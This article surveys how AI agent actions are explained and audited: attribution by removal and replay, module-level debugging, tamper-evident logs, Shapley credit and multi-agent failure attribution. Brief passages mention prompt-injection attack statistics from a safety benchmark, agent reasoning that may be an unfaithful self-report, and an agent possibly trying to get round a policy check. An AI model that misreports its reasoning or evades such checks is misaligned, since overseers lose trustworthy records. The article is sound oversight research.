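# Explaining what AI agents do: module-level logs, causal attribution and explainers built for a task

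## What it means to explain an agent's action

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions one step at a time and carries them out with tools such as a web search, a database or a payment service. Explaining one of its actions means giving the reason it took that action rather than another. The reason may be many steps back, in something the user wrote, a search result, or a note the agent stored weeks earlier.

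Most methods for explaining AI systems were developed for models that take one input, such as a loan application, and return one output. These methods score each part of the input by its influence on the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents do not fit this pattern. An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, and its success or failure depends on the whole sequence.

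### How an agent runs

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

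Codex sends the history again with every query, so the current run can affect the model's choice only through what is in the prompt at that moment. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes outside the prompt from which the program retrieves a few when they seem relevant.

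Suppose an office worker asks such an agent to book a train for a colleague, Ana. Leaving out the standing instructions, the run has six parts:

| | Component | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | User message | Book Ana a ticket from York to London on Friday, arriving before noon. |
| 2 | Retrieved memory | Last month the user asked for the cheapest fare. |
| 3 | Timetable search and result | 07:31, one change, arrives 10:20, £38. 08:02, direct, arrives 10:01, £74. |
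| 4 | Written reasoning | Both trains arrive before noon. The 07:31 is cheaper, so book that. |
| 5 | Seat check and result | Seats available on the 07:31. |
| 6 | Action | Buy one ticket for the 07:31. |

Researchers call the ordered sequence a trajectory and each item in it a component. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, write a trajectory as τ = (c₁, …, c_T). Every component before an action c_t is a candidate for explaining it, so the candidates here are components 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues count a tool call and its result as one component, as the table does. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, count the two separately and give every component a type: user message, thought, tool call, observation or memory. The choice of unit matters because a method that scores components cannot pick out anything smaller than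 one.

Ana would have preferred the direct train. Why did the agent buy the 07:31?

### Record, dependence and mechanism

One kind of answer is the table itself, a record of what happened. It shows that the direct train was in the search result, so the agent did not miss it for lack of information. But it does not show what the purchase depended on, because the same six lines fit several explanations. The agent may have bought the 07:31 because of the old note about cheap fares, because the search listed that train first, or because the model tends to buy the cheaper of two trains with or without a note.

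Component 4 gives price as the reason for the purchase, but it is only text that the model produced on the way to buying. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that written reasoning is a self-report and can diverge from what drove the behaviour. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what produced the action, and a reader of the record cannot tell whether component 4 is faithful. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write that traces in general record what each step did, but an investigator has to infer what the step relied on.

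A feature can be common among an agent's failures only because it is common in the test material. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs built to test safety. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack worked, the harmful content had reached the agent in a reply from an online service and not from a local file. Service replies also delivered the harmful content in 225 of the 266 task pairs that the researchers could classify, or 84.6%. After adjustment, the odds ratio between the two routes was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show that either route was more dangerous.

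A stronger claim is that the purchase depended on the memory, meaning that the agent would have acted differently without it. This can be tested by removing the memory and running the agent again. If the agent then buys the direct train, the purchase did depend on the memory in this run, but we still don't know how the model got from the note to the purchase. It may have compared the two fares, or it may have taken the top row of the table once the word "cheapest" appeared, because travel sites often sort by price. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, and the difference would show only on a site that lists the most expensive train first.

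In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, browse live websites and choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model named something that was not on the list, often a search box the page did not have. The model's choice depended on the list, since scrambling the list lowered its average probability of writing "Search" to 0.33, whereas scrambling the task description left it at 0.67.

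The team then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and it could often predict an invalid action before the model wrote anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, it scored the invalid one higher about 80% of the time. Pushing the internal activity along a direction found with such a probe corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Much of this effect disappeared when the team changed the format of the list, and adjusting the parts of the network that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of cases. The team could predict the failure and mostly correct it without being able to explain how the model arrived at it.

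### Measuring dependence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an action's tokens gives the probability of the whole action. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If the model gives the purchase of the 07:31 a probability of 0.90 with components 1 to 5 in the prompt, the log-probability is ln 0.90 = −0.11. A log-probability closer to zero means the action is more likely.

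The simplest test of dependence is removal, also called leave-one-out. The researcher deletes one component, keeps the others exactly as they were and computes the log-probability again:

score(cᵢ) = log p(action | all components) − log p(action | all components except cᵢ)

Chen and colleagues also divide by the number of tokens, so that long actions do not score higher for their length alone. With invented numbers, and without that division, the ticket run might come out like this:

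| Removed component | Probability of the purchase | Drop in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. User message | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2. Memory | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 3. Timetable search | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 4. Written reasoning | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5. Seat check | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The memory has a low removal score, but component 4 still contains the preference for the cheaper train, and the model can pick it up from there. Aghzal and colleagues found the same effect in their web agent. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier. Scrambling the action list in those steps did not change the agent's choice, because the element also appeared in the history. A low removal score therefore shows that the action did not need the component while everything else stayed in place, but the component may still have influenced the action.

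Removal also requires access to the model's probabilities. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) note that many deployed agents run on closed models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface, and they use small open models as substitutes. They add that they trace the basis of an action in the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation.

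Replaying the run with one change avoids the problem of the second copy. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines this as replacing one step, keeping the steps before it, and executing all the later ones again. In the ticket example, that means keeping the user's message, deleting the memory, and letting the agent search, reason and buy again. A single replay proves little because a model's output varies from run to run, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) runs each version many times and compares how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the agent buys the 07:31 in 18 of 20 replays with the memory and in 5 of 20 without it. Deleting the memory then lowers the rate from 90% to 25%, a drop of 65 percentage points, whereas removal had scored the memory at 0.06. The results differ because the agent now writes its reasoning without having seen the memory.

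The 20 unchanged replays are needed because runs can differ even when nothing is deliberately changed. Shah explains that models on a provider's servers do not reproduce their outputs exactly, even at their most deterministic setting, because rounding in the arithmetic varies with how the server groups requests. The agent's environment can also change between runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored each one and compared what followed with the live run, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies had identical checksums, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. The saved states omitted the random-number generator's position. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

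The final grade never changed in this test, and nobody has measured whether such mismatches alter what a model does. Still, Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains a failure by replay should report how closely an unedited replay matches the original, which is a small effort compared with the risk. For the ticket agent, a mismatch could arise simply because the 08:02 sold out before the replay.

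Scores like these rank the candidate components, and researchers judge a method by where it ranks the known cause. Hit@1 is the share of runs in which the cause comes first. Mean reciprocal rank also gives partial credit for lower ranks. Each run scores 1 divided by the cause's rank, so fourth place scores 1/4, and the metric is the average over runs. If the memory is the true cause of Ana's ticket, removal ranked it fourth. With two more runs in which the cause comes first and second, Hit@1 is 1/3, or 0.33, and mean reciprocal rank is (1/4 + 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.58.

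Removal reached a Hit@1 of 0.54 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.71 over the 1,349 runs that Chen and colleagues scored. These scores measure agreement with the labeled "known cause" in each run. A language model helped write the labels and people reviewed them, and the team concedes that some runs allow other plausible answers.

### Who is asking

The agent's developer wants to know what to fix. The memory store may have applied a preference from an earlier booking to Ana's trip, and the developer needs the whole trajectory, including errors and the state of the environment, to find that out. An auditor may not care about the fare. Nian and colleagues list what an auditor has to determine: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the company requires approval before a purchase, the auditor can't tell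 whether the purchase complied from a log without a field for approvals, however many events it holds.

According to *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), users ask why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. The office worker would probably also ask whether the ticket can still be changed. Ana, by contrast, never dealt with the agent and may not know that one was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that someone like her may need only the action that concerned her, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. Giving her the full trajectory could expose the user's private data.

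### Why explaining each part does not explain the run

Engineers build agents from modules, each with its own function, such as memory, planning or tool use. Good methods exist for explaining some modules separately, but Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that these explanations, even taken together, do not explain the whole run. They object to Shapley values, a common way of dividing credit among inputs, and describe three other obstacles. They support these with arguments rather than experiments, but the ticket agent gives a fair idea of how serious the obstacles are.

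The evidence about an agent's different steps comes in incompatible forms. If the timetable had arrived as an image, a map of important pixels would explain how the model read it. A set of weights on words might explain the reasoning, and a line in a log the purchase. These forms have no common scale for judging whether a misread pixel or a badly chosen tool did more harm. Replay partly provides one, because it measures every change by the same outcome, here the share of runs that end with the 07:31, but it works only for the parts an investigator can alter.

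Errors also surface late. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a perception error at step t narrows the reasoning at t+2, affects tool choice at t+4 and causes a visible failure only at t+7. Each intermediate step can look sensible given the one before it, like the seat check on the 07:31. Results from Chen and colleagues' benchmark support this. For unsafe actions, removal ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of runs when that cause came immediately before the action, and in 37% when anything came between them.

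Finally, runs overlap in time. A booking service handles many customers at once, and another customer's run might hold the last seats on the 08:02 for a few seconds, just as Ana's search goes out. Her record would then show a search that returned one train, but the reason would be in the other customer's trajectory. Zhu and colleagues expect a failure in such a system to generate thousands of explanations of single components, with no way to tell which request went wrong or whether the cause was a bad decision or competition for a resource. Labelling every entry with its run would show whose request failed, but an investigator would still have to read both runs side by side to find the held seats.

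## Logging an agent module by module

A log is easier to search when each entry carries the name of the module that produced it. If the ticket agent buys the wrong train, the developer can then ask whether the memory, the plan or the tool call went wrong, and repair that module. Kunlun Zhu, Zijia Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, built a debugging system called AgentDebug on this idea. It sorts errors into five groups:

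| Module | Types of error |
| --- | --- |
| Memory | Recalling something that never happened, failing to retrieve a note, over-simplifying |
| Reflection (the agent's review of its own progress) | Misjudging progress, misreading the outcome of an action |
| Planning | Inefficient plan, ignored constraint |
| Action | Wrong format, wrong parameters, action out of line with the plan |
| System | Step limit reached, tool failure, fault in the environment |

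### The earliest error that mattered

Suppose the office worker asks for another ticket, and this time adds that Ana needs a direct train. This invented run fails:

| Step | What happens | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent plans to search, check seats and buy. | None |
| 2 | It searches for trains on "Friday", and the service rejects the date. | Action: wrong parameter |
| 3 | It searches again with the full date. The result lists the 07:31 (£38, one change) and the 08:02 (£74, direct). | None |
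| 4 | It writes a note to replace the long search result: "07:31, £38; 08:02, £74." | Memory: over-simplification |
| 5 | It chooses the 07:31 because it is cheaper. | Planning: ignored constraint |
| 6 | It reviews the choice and finds that every requirement is met. | Reflection: misjudged progress |
| 7 | It buys the 07:31. | None |

Four of the seven steps contain an error, and the developer should start with step 4. Correcting step 2 would have changed nothing, because the agent recovered at step 3. Correcting step 5 or step 6 might have saved the run, but by then the agent no longer had the number of changes available.

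*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a step the critical error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with all previous steps unchanged and the rest of the run unfolding correctly. The last condition is too broad if read literally. The run would have succeeded if everything after step 2 had gone correctly, so step 2 would qualify even though it is not to blame. The human annotators therefore set aside mistakes that the agent later repaired.

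AgentDebug looks for the critical error in two stages. First, a language model reads the log step by step and lists possible errors under the five headings. In the second stage, a model reads the whole trajectory and that list, picks the error that led to the failure, and writes feedback for the agent. A critical error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but AgentDebug relies on a model's judgement of this instead of replaying the run with the correction.

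To test the system, the researchers annotated 200 failed runs: 100 from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text, 50 from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 50 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentDebug's accuracy in identifying the step was 17% higher than the strongest alternative's, and its "all-correct" accuracy, which counts only fully correct diagnoses, was 24% higher. When agents tried again with its feedback, their success rate rose by up to 26% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 63%. A second attempt can succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, so this last figure is better evidence that the feedback helps than that the diagnosis is correct. According to *AgentDebug*, a later version of the paper, the team also had several models propose and review diagnoses of further runs. A small model trained on the results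 detected errors better than GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

These gains are relative, and the absolute accuracy is low. When Qi and colleagues ran AgentDebug on its own test data, it named the right step in 21% of the ALFWorld runs, 36% of the GAIA runs and 20% of the WebShop runs. They also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the full log and asked for the critical step, and it was right in 19%, 31% and 32% of the runs. On 400 customer-service runs, AgentDebug scored 26%, while seven models prompted the same way as Gemini scored between 42% and 53%. Qi and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result still casts some doubt on the idea that sorting errors by module makes the critical one easier to find.

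Part of the reason may be that failed runs contain many errors. Three annotators found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, an average of 7.62 per run, and only one in each run was critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 stayed unrepaired but did no harm. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count. A search through every module therefore produces a long list of real mistakes, most of which do not explain the failure.

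Qi and colleagues' method adds a filter. It checks whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error had a lasting effect on the outcome, such as an irreversible purchase or a repair that used up more than half the run. A language model then chooses among the remaining errors. The method averaged 34% over seven sets of runs, compared with 24% for AgentDebug and 31% for Gemini alone. On coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, it reached only 24%. Some of the remaining misses may reflect disagreement about the correct label, since the annotators agreed less on coding runs (Fleiss' kappa 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on customer service (0.91).

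*AgentDebugX* (Kunlun Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up toolkit by the AgentDebug researchers, adds a rerun after the diagnosis and repair. The rerun at least shows when fixing the diagnosed error makes no difference.

### What a module-level record contains

Any such diagnosis needs a log that keeps the parts of the agent separate. The closest thing to a common format is *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their activity. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named attributes. A span also holds the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to, so a flat list of spans can be assembled into a tree. In an agent's log, the whole run is one span, and the model queries and tool calls are spans beneath it.

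Here is a shortened record of step 3 in the failed run, with made-up values:

```
trace_id: 7f3a

span a1: invoke_agent ticket_agent
  parent: none
  gen_ai.agent.version: 2.3

span b3: chat example-model
  parent: a1
  gen_ai.output.messages: [request to run search_trains, id call_02]

span b4: execute_tool search_trains
  parent: a1
  start, end: 09:14:06.120, 09:14:06.840
  gen_ai.tool.call.id: call_02
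  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments:
    {"from": "York", "to": "London", "date": "2026-05-15"}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result:
    [{"departs": "07:31", "price": 38, "changes": 1},
     {"departs": "08:02", "price": 74, "changes": 0}]
```

The identifier call_02 connects the model's request in b3 with its execution in b4. The arguments show that the agent searched for the right day, and the result shows that it received the number of changes, so the developer can rule out the search tool and check the later steps.

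The developer gets this much detail only if the settings allow it. TraeAI's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a guide to the format, notes that storing message text is optional because prompts can hold private data. A log without message text can still show that the agent queried the model after the search, but it would not include the shortened note from step 4.

The format is also still changing. The conventions have the status "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions. Version 1.37 moved the chat history onto the span or into a single event, because recording every message as its own event had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 added one for workflows. In spring 2026 the list of agent spans covered creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and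 executing a tool, but had no separate entry for planning or reflection.

That gap matters for the failed ticket run. The model wrote steps 4, 5 and 6 as text, so they all end up inside chat spans, and someone still has to decide which sentences are memory and which are planning. When Qi and colleagues sorted the critical errors in their data by phase, reasoning accounted for 61% of them in customer-service runs and 57% in coding runs. Tool calls have the cleanest records, but most of the critical errors are elsewhere. *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (Judy Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, advises developers to build in tracing at the boundaries between modules, for planning and memory as well as tool calls. Developers can do this with custom spans, but other people's software may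 not be able to read the resulting log.

Error flags can mislead too. Honeycomb, a company that sells software for viewing such logs, advises developers to copy a failed tool call's error status to its parent span. In the ticket run, this would flag the whole run as an error because of the rejected date, which the agent fixed at once. The note at step 4 would get no flag, because the program recorded no failure there.

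### When a log counts as evidence

A developer usually trusts the log because they wrote the program that produced it, but an auditor or a court may have to rely on a log that belongs to the company under investigation. Nian and colleagues turn the auditor's five questions into five conditions on the log, and argue that an audit fails if any one of them is not met.

The log must first allow the auditor to reconstruct each relevant action, which takes more than an entry for every action. If an agent queries a database and the log omits the arguments and the returned data, the log covers the action, but the auditor can't reconstruct it. This happens when a developer leaves logging of message and tool content switched off. The log must also cover the stages between actions. In one example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check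 blocked a first version of the email or that a person approved the second. Without those entries, nobody can distinguish an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the policy.

The third condition is that the log contains enough to decide whether the agent broke a rule. For rules that a program can check, Nian and colleagues allow three results: complied, violated and undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable whenever it depends on a field missing from the record of every relevant step. The sample record above, for example, has no field for approvals.

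Fourth, the log must show the chain of responsibility. When agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses an outside service that returns private data, an entry for B's call alone doesn't show who started the task. The OpenTelemetry attributes have a similar limit. An agent's name, identifier and version show which software ran, as TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* observes, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent to act and under what constraints.

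The last condition is protection against alteration, and the other four depend on it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | Protection |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None: anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together. |
| 2 | Hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it. |
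| 3 | Signed: an outsider can verify the log without relying on the original system. |

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

hₖ = H(entryₖ, hₖ₋₁)

Suppose someone edits the search result in entry 4 to make the 07:31 a direct train. A verifier who recomputes the chain will get a different h₄ from the stored one, and because each code depends on the one before it, h₅ and every later code will differ too. Someone who controls the whole file could recompute and replace the stored codes, so a signature is stronger, provided that person can't get the signing key. But a signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, so it will still be valid if the program wrote a false entry or left one out.

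In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a single model query usually takes. Yet only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Dividing credit among modules

Besides finding which module failed in one run, developers want to know how much each module contributes overall, for instance to decide where a better model is worth paying for. Modules depend on each other (a good memory is useless to an agent with no tools to act on it), so removing one module at a time gives an unreliable answer.

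The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, handles this by averaging. Imagine switching the modules on one after another, in every possible order, and noting how much success improves when a given module's turn comes. The average of those improvements is its Shapley value. For a set N of n modules, where v(S) is the success rate with only the modules in S switched on, module i receives

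φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i.

Take an agent with memory, planning and tools, and suppose it has these success rates on a set of booking tasks:

| Modules switched on | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| Memory | 10% |
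| Planning | 16% |
| Tools | 40% |
| Memory and planning | 22% |
| Memory and tools | 58% |
| Planning and tools | 46% |
| All three | 70% |

The three modules can be added in six orders. Memory comes first in two of them and adds nothing (10 − 10). In one order it comes second, after planning, and adds 6 points (22 − 16). In another it comes second, after tools, and adds 18 (58 − 40). In the other two it comes last and adds 24 (70 − 46). Its Shapley value is therefore (0 + 0 + 6 + 18 + 24 + 24) / 6 = 12 points. The same calculation gives planning 9 and tools 39, and the three values add up to 60, the rise from 10% to 70%. Removing one module at a time from the full agent would credit memory with 24 points, planning with 12 and tools with 48, which adds up to 84 points, 24 more than the actual rise.

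Judy Zhu and colleagues object that most of these combinations are undefined for a real agent, because an agent without perception cannot run at all. Their basic agent has three modules: perception, which takes in the input, reasoning, and action. If it needs all three, only one of the eight combinations produces an agent. Counting the other seven as failures would make the formula give each module a third of the credit, regardless of how well it works. If the agent succeeded 60% of the time, each module would get 20 percentage points of credit, even if perception caused every failure.

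*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by replacing modules instead of removing them. Its benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Each module has a default version that runs on Llama3-8b-instruct, a small open model, and a test version that runs on the model being assessed. The benchmark covers all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of default and test modules, on more than 1,500 tasks in areas such as shopping, ticket ordering and mathematics. Every combination is a working agent, so v(S) is always defined.

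The objection thus fails against CapaBench, but the swap changes what the result means. A Shapley value in CapaBench measures how much the agent gains when a stronger model replaces Llama3-8b in a module, not how much the module itself is worth. If Llama3-8b already reflects well enough for shopping, reflection will score close to zero, even though an agent with no reflection might do badly. A different default model would give different values. For a developer choosing which model to use in each module, the gain from a stronger model is probably the more useful measurement.

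Some modules can be switched off. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests an agent built on a model with 8 billion parameters, using all 32 combinations of five optional parts: tool use, a reasoning step, reflection, memory and planning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning had one of −0.029 (95% interval −0.055 to −0.003), so adding planning made the agent worse on average. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent with all five parts solved 24%, while the one with only tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43%. The five Shapley values for those problems add up to 0.24, the full agent's score, so the agent with every part switched off must have either scored about zero or been counted as zero. These are low scores on easy problems, and planning may well help a stronger model. But for optional parts like these,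 most of the combinations that Judy Zhu and colleagues call undefined do exist.

The number of combinations doubles with each module, so an agent with ten modules would need 1,024 versions, each tested on enough tasks to give a stable success rate. The result is still an average, so a memory module that adds 12 points to the success rate over many bookings may have had no effect on a particular booking, or may have caused it to fail.

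### Tendencies across runs and the fault in one run

Chaduvula and colleagues compared averages of this kind with direct checks against the log. An agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights, and a browser agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 then read the log of every run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six rules the agent had broken.

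The team then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success on the airline tasks from the six marks alone. To see which marks the prediction relied on, they computed SHAP scores, which are Shapley values with the inputs of a prediction model in the place of modules. The table gives the average size of each score, ignoring its sign:

| Rule | Broken in failed runs | Broken in successful runs | SHAP score |
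| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act in line with the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Keep track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Call tools correctly | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Choose the right tool | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Keep to the plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

Losing track of the state was the problem most clearly linked to failure. Runs marked with it succeeded 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for the others, a relative drop of 49%. But only 16 runs were marked this way, of which 10 failed. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, with 28 successes and 22 failures reported in one place and percentages that fit only 31 and 19 in another.

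The SHAP scores highlight much the same rules, but they would mislead anyone using them to explain a particular failure. Incorrect tool calls rank third, nearly level with losing track of the state, although successful agents made them more often than unsuccessful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the successful agents were attempting more complex tool use and that their mistakes were recoverable. They conclude that the scores describe what the regression relies on across many runs, not what made any one run fail. The marks, by contrast, belong to a single run, and a developer can trace them to the steps where the agent lost track of a booking.

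This contrast is partly due to the experiment's design. The regression's input was six yes-or-no marks per run, with no data on individual steps, so no score computed from it could have identified a step. The experiment shows that averages over summaries lose the location of a fault, but it does not show that attribution methods cannot find it. Both sides of the comparison also depend on the judgement of one model, GPT-5, and the team leaves checks by people or by fixed rules to later work.

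Only two of the 33 runs on the web tasks succeeded. GPT-5 marked a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. The team calls this kind of error a hard blocker, but if GPT-5 had marked 15 of the 33 runs at random, it would have left both successes unmarked 29% of the time.

Even when a mark is correct, the broken rule it identifies may not have caused the failure. On the airline tasks, agents failed to notice or recover from an error in 68% of failed runs and 68% of successful ones. Replacing the judge with stricter checks may not solve this problem. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx as an alternative to letting a single model guess. AgentRx treats a run as a system trace to validate and flags the steps that violate explicit constraints. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it identified the critical step in 23% of runs on average, about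 the same as AgentDebug.

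## Finding which agent and which step made a team of agents fail

Developers often split a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. One may plan the work while others browse the web, write code or check results. If the team fails, the developer needs to know both what was at fault, such as a plan or a memory, and which agent it belonged to. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the responsible agent and step.

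### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that much of the later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. For 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent built a separate team for each question, and the logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a fixed team that includes a planner (the Orchestrator) and a web browser (WebSurfer). These logs are mostly longer, with up to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks.

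The benchmark asks for the decisive error, which is the critical error under another name, together with the agent that made it. If τ⁽ⁱ’ᵗ⁾ is the failed run τ with agent i's action at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ’ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the correct answer.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the logs. They discussed every label that one of them was unsure about, between 15% and 30% of each person's share, until all three agreed. Their instructions differed slightly from the formula, which picks the earliest decisive step by any agent. The experts had to pick the agent with the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent, and they had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

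### Three ways to search a log

In this invented run, the user asks a team of four agents to book Ana a direct train from York to London on Friday, arriving before noon:

| Step | Agent | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planner | Asks the Searcher for Friday trains from York to London that arrive before noon. |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports the 07:31 (£38, arrives 10:20) and the 08:02 (£74, arrives 10:01), but not the number of changes. |
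| 3 | Planner | Picks the 07:31 because it is cheaper, and asks the Checker whether it meets the request. |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the 07:31 because it arrives before noon. |
| 5 | Planner | Tells the Buyer to book it. |
| 6 | Buyer | Tries to pay, but the payment page times out. |
| 7 | Buyer | Tries again and buys the ticket. |
| 8 | Planner | Tells the user that the booking is complete. |

Suppose the annotators blame the Searcher at step 2, because a full report would have shown that the 07:31 was not direct. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find such a step.

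The simplest method is to give the model the request and the whole log, then ask which agent caused the failure, at which step and why. The model can see how everything turned out, but it may pick the most visible mistake, which in this example is perhaps the Planner's choice at step 3.

Another way is to have the model check the steps one at a time. It first gets the request and step 1 and judges whether that step contains an error that could hinder the task. If not, it gets steps 1 and 2 and judges step 2, and so on until it finds an error. In the example it should stop at step 2. But if it marks step 1 as an error because the Planner never mentioned a direct train, the search ends before the model gets the later steps.

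The last method is repeated halving. The model is given steps 1 to 8 and decides which half contains the critical mistake, then does the same with steps 1 to 4 and with steps 1 and 2. Eight steps need only three answers, but the model can't correct a wrong one. If the payment problem at step 6 makes it choose the second half, it won't consider step 2 again.

The methods also differ in how much the model reads. Counting repeats, it reads 8 steps with the first method, 3 with the second (36 if it finds no error) and 14 with halving. On the Magentic-One logs, the methods averaged about 17,000, 88,000 and 35,000 tokens, respectively.

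The original tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When it did not know the correct answer to the question the team had been working on, it scored as follows:

| Method | Right agent, CaptainAgent | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, CaptainAgent | Right step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
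| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

When given the whole log, GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time, but it named the right step less often than the random baseline. Providing the correct answer helped the step-by-step method most, raising its step accuracy to 25.5% on the CaptainAgent logs. On the longest Magentic-One logs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

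However, the random baseline for the CaptainAgent logs looks too high. The logs have between 5 and 10 steps and average about nine, so picking a step at random, with equal chances, would be right at most about 12% of the time. Against that baseline, reading the whole log was about as accurate as guessing, rather than worse.

Part of the problem was the prompt, which made the model count the log entries to give a step number. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. With the whole log and the task's correct answer in the prompt, these changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 24%.

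### Newer models and error propagation

Models released since then do much better with the same simple methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them with the step-by-step method in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the CaptainAgent logs, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the Magentic-One logs. The percentages imply that the test used only 63 CaptainAgent logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, so the 39% is 11 out of 28.

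Other researchers try to trace how an error spread through the team before they assign blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called EMFA to separate the source of an error from its consequences.

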